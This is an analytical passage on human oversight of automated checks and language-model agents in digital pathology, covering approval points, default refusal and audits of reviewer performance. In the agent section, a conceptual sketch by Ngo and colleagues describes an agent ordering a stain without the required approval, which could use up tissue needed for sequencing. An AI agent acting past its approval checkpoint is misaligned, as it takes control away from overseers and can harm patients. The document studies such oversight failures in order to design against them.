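In the European Society of Digital and Integrative Pathology's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Implementation of a Digital Pathology Workflow*, Fraggetta, L'Imperio and colleagues (2021) advise laboratories to study their existing workflow and its quality-control checkpoints before going digital. They also recommend tracking everyone who handles a sample, through a log-in or personal code at each workstation.

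Such tracking would record who accepted a scan, but not whether that person looked at it properly. Fraggetta and colleagues expect future laboratory systems to log which areas of an image a person viewed and at what magnification. A laboratory could then check whether a technician had opened a scan before accepting it. The recommendations are based on the panel's expertise and agreement, so they aren't evidence that any particular checkpoint catches more errors.

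A 2013 guideline on lung cancer mutation testing, from the College of American Pathologists and two other societies, relates more closely to specimen adequacy. Under it, a pathologist should assess the tumour content of each specimen, and each laboratory should set the minimum proportion and number of cancer cells that its test needs. Letting software accept samples without a pathologist's involvement would depart from this advice. The guideline classes these points as expert consensus, and the studies described earlier show that pathologists often disagree when they estimate tumour cell percentage.

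The College does ask laboratories to measure people's performance when they first adopt digital slides. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (2022) recommends that pathologists diagnose at least 60 cases twice, once from glass and once on screen, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should investigate. A laboratory could test automated checks in a similar way, by having reviewers judge the same specimens with and without the software's output. It would need to include enough cases in which the software is wrong, because 60 ordinary cases might contain none.

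### Approval points for language-model agents

Ngo and colleagues consider where people should review AI agents, which act as well as advise. These agents are programs built on large language models that can search records, use other software and carry out several steps towards a goal. For each possible use in pathology, they name the agent's most important action and the main check a person should make.

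| Task | What the agent may do | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a patient's history | Read records | Important findings, against the original documents |
| Suggest further stains | Order them after approval | Each proposed stain and the reason for it |
| Start a test that policy requires after a certain diagnosis | Order it after approval | The agent's reading of the diagnosis, and the test |
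| Report a significant diagnosis to a doctor | Send a message | The recipient and the message |
| Share out cases among pathologists | Assign routine cases itself | Exceptions and rejected assignments |

These are proposals without trial data, and Ngo and colleagues describe their worked examples as conceptual sketches. One sketch also shows how easily a check can be left out. In the table, a person confirms a required test before the agent orders it, but in the simplified workflow for bowel cancer, the agent finds that no result exists and orders the stain without approval. In a real laboratory, that stain could use tissue needed for sequencing.

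They argue that an approval click isn't meaningful oversight if the reviewer can't understand the proposal or lacks the time or authority to challenge it. They recommend showing reviewers all the information they need and making refusal the default for important decisions. A default refusal would stop an agent from acting before anyone has answered, but a busy reviewer could still approve everything. Refusal also isn't always the safer choice. If an agent proposes releasing an adequate biopsy for sequencing, a default refusal wrongly holds the biopsy until someone responds.

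Ngo and colleagues also recommend monitoring approval rates. They suggest that a laboratory might further automate a step that people almost always approve and redesign one that they rarely approve. Further automation is risky unless the laboratory also measures the agent's error rate, because approval rates, like override rates, mean little without it.

Their advice on testing is more useful here. Before an agent can affect patients, they would run it on live work without letting it act, and test whether users are prone to automation bias. They would also measure how often the agent makes wrong proposals, how often it fails to refer a case to a person, and how often people override it. A laboratory could then compare overrides with actual errors.

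### Whether a duty to oversee improves detection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the staff who use it. Green proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

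Green was writing about government decisions, but a laboratory could have the same problem if Leica's program and a technician both pass a scan with a missing core. FDA leaves the final decision on the image to the pathologist, so there is someone to hold responsible, but that doesn't make the pathologist more likely to notice the missing core.

The experiments only partly support Green's doubts. Pathologists in the lung trial seldom corrected the software's errors, but reviewers of blood smears corrected many mislabelled blasts. So people can sometimes oversee software well, but a rule that assumes they always can is hard to defend without tests of the task in question.

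One reply to Green is that regulators could make the duty testable by requiring records of errors and overrides. For each item, the laboratory would record the software's output, the reviewer's decision, whether the reviewer saw the output before deciding, and any later evidence of whether the software or the reviewer was right, such as the DNA yield. Because many false passes leave no such evidence, the laboratory would also need to audit a random sample or insert cases with known faults.

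A regulator could then set a standard for the result of the review, such as catching at least half of the inserted faults. If reviewers caught 20 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably be between 13% and 29%, so the laboratory would clearly have failed. It would have to change the display, the workload or the placement of the review, or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

The standard should not be a minimum override rate, since reviewers could meet that by rejecting good specimens. The standard would also work better for a whole laboratory than for individuals. If ten reviewers shared those 100 inserted cases, each would see only ten, and someone who caught one might be just as good a reviewer as someone who caught three. Disciplining reviewers over such small differences could encourage them to hold doubtful specimens to protect themselves, and some patients would then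 have unnecessary biopsies.
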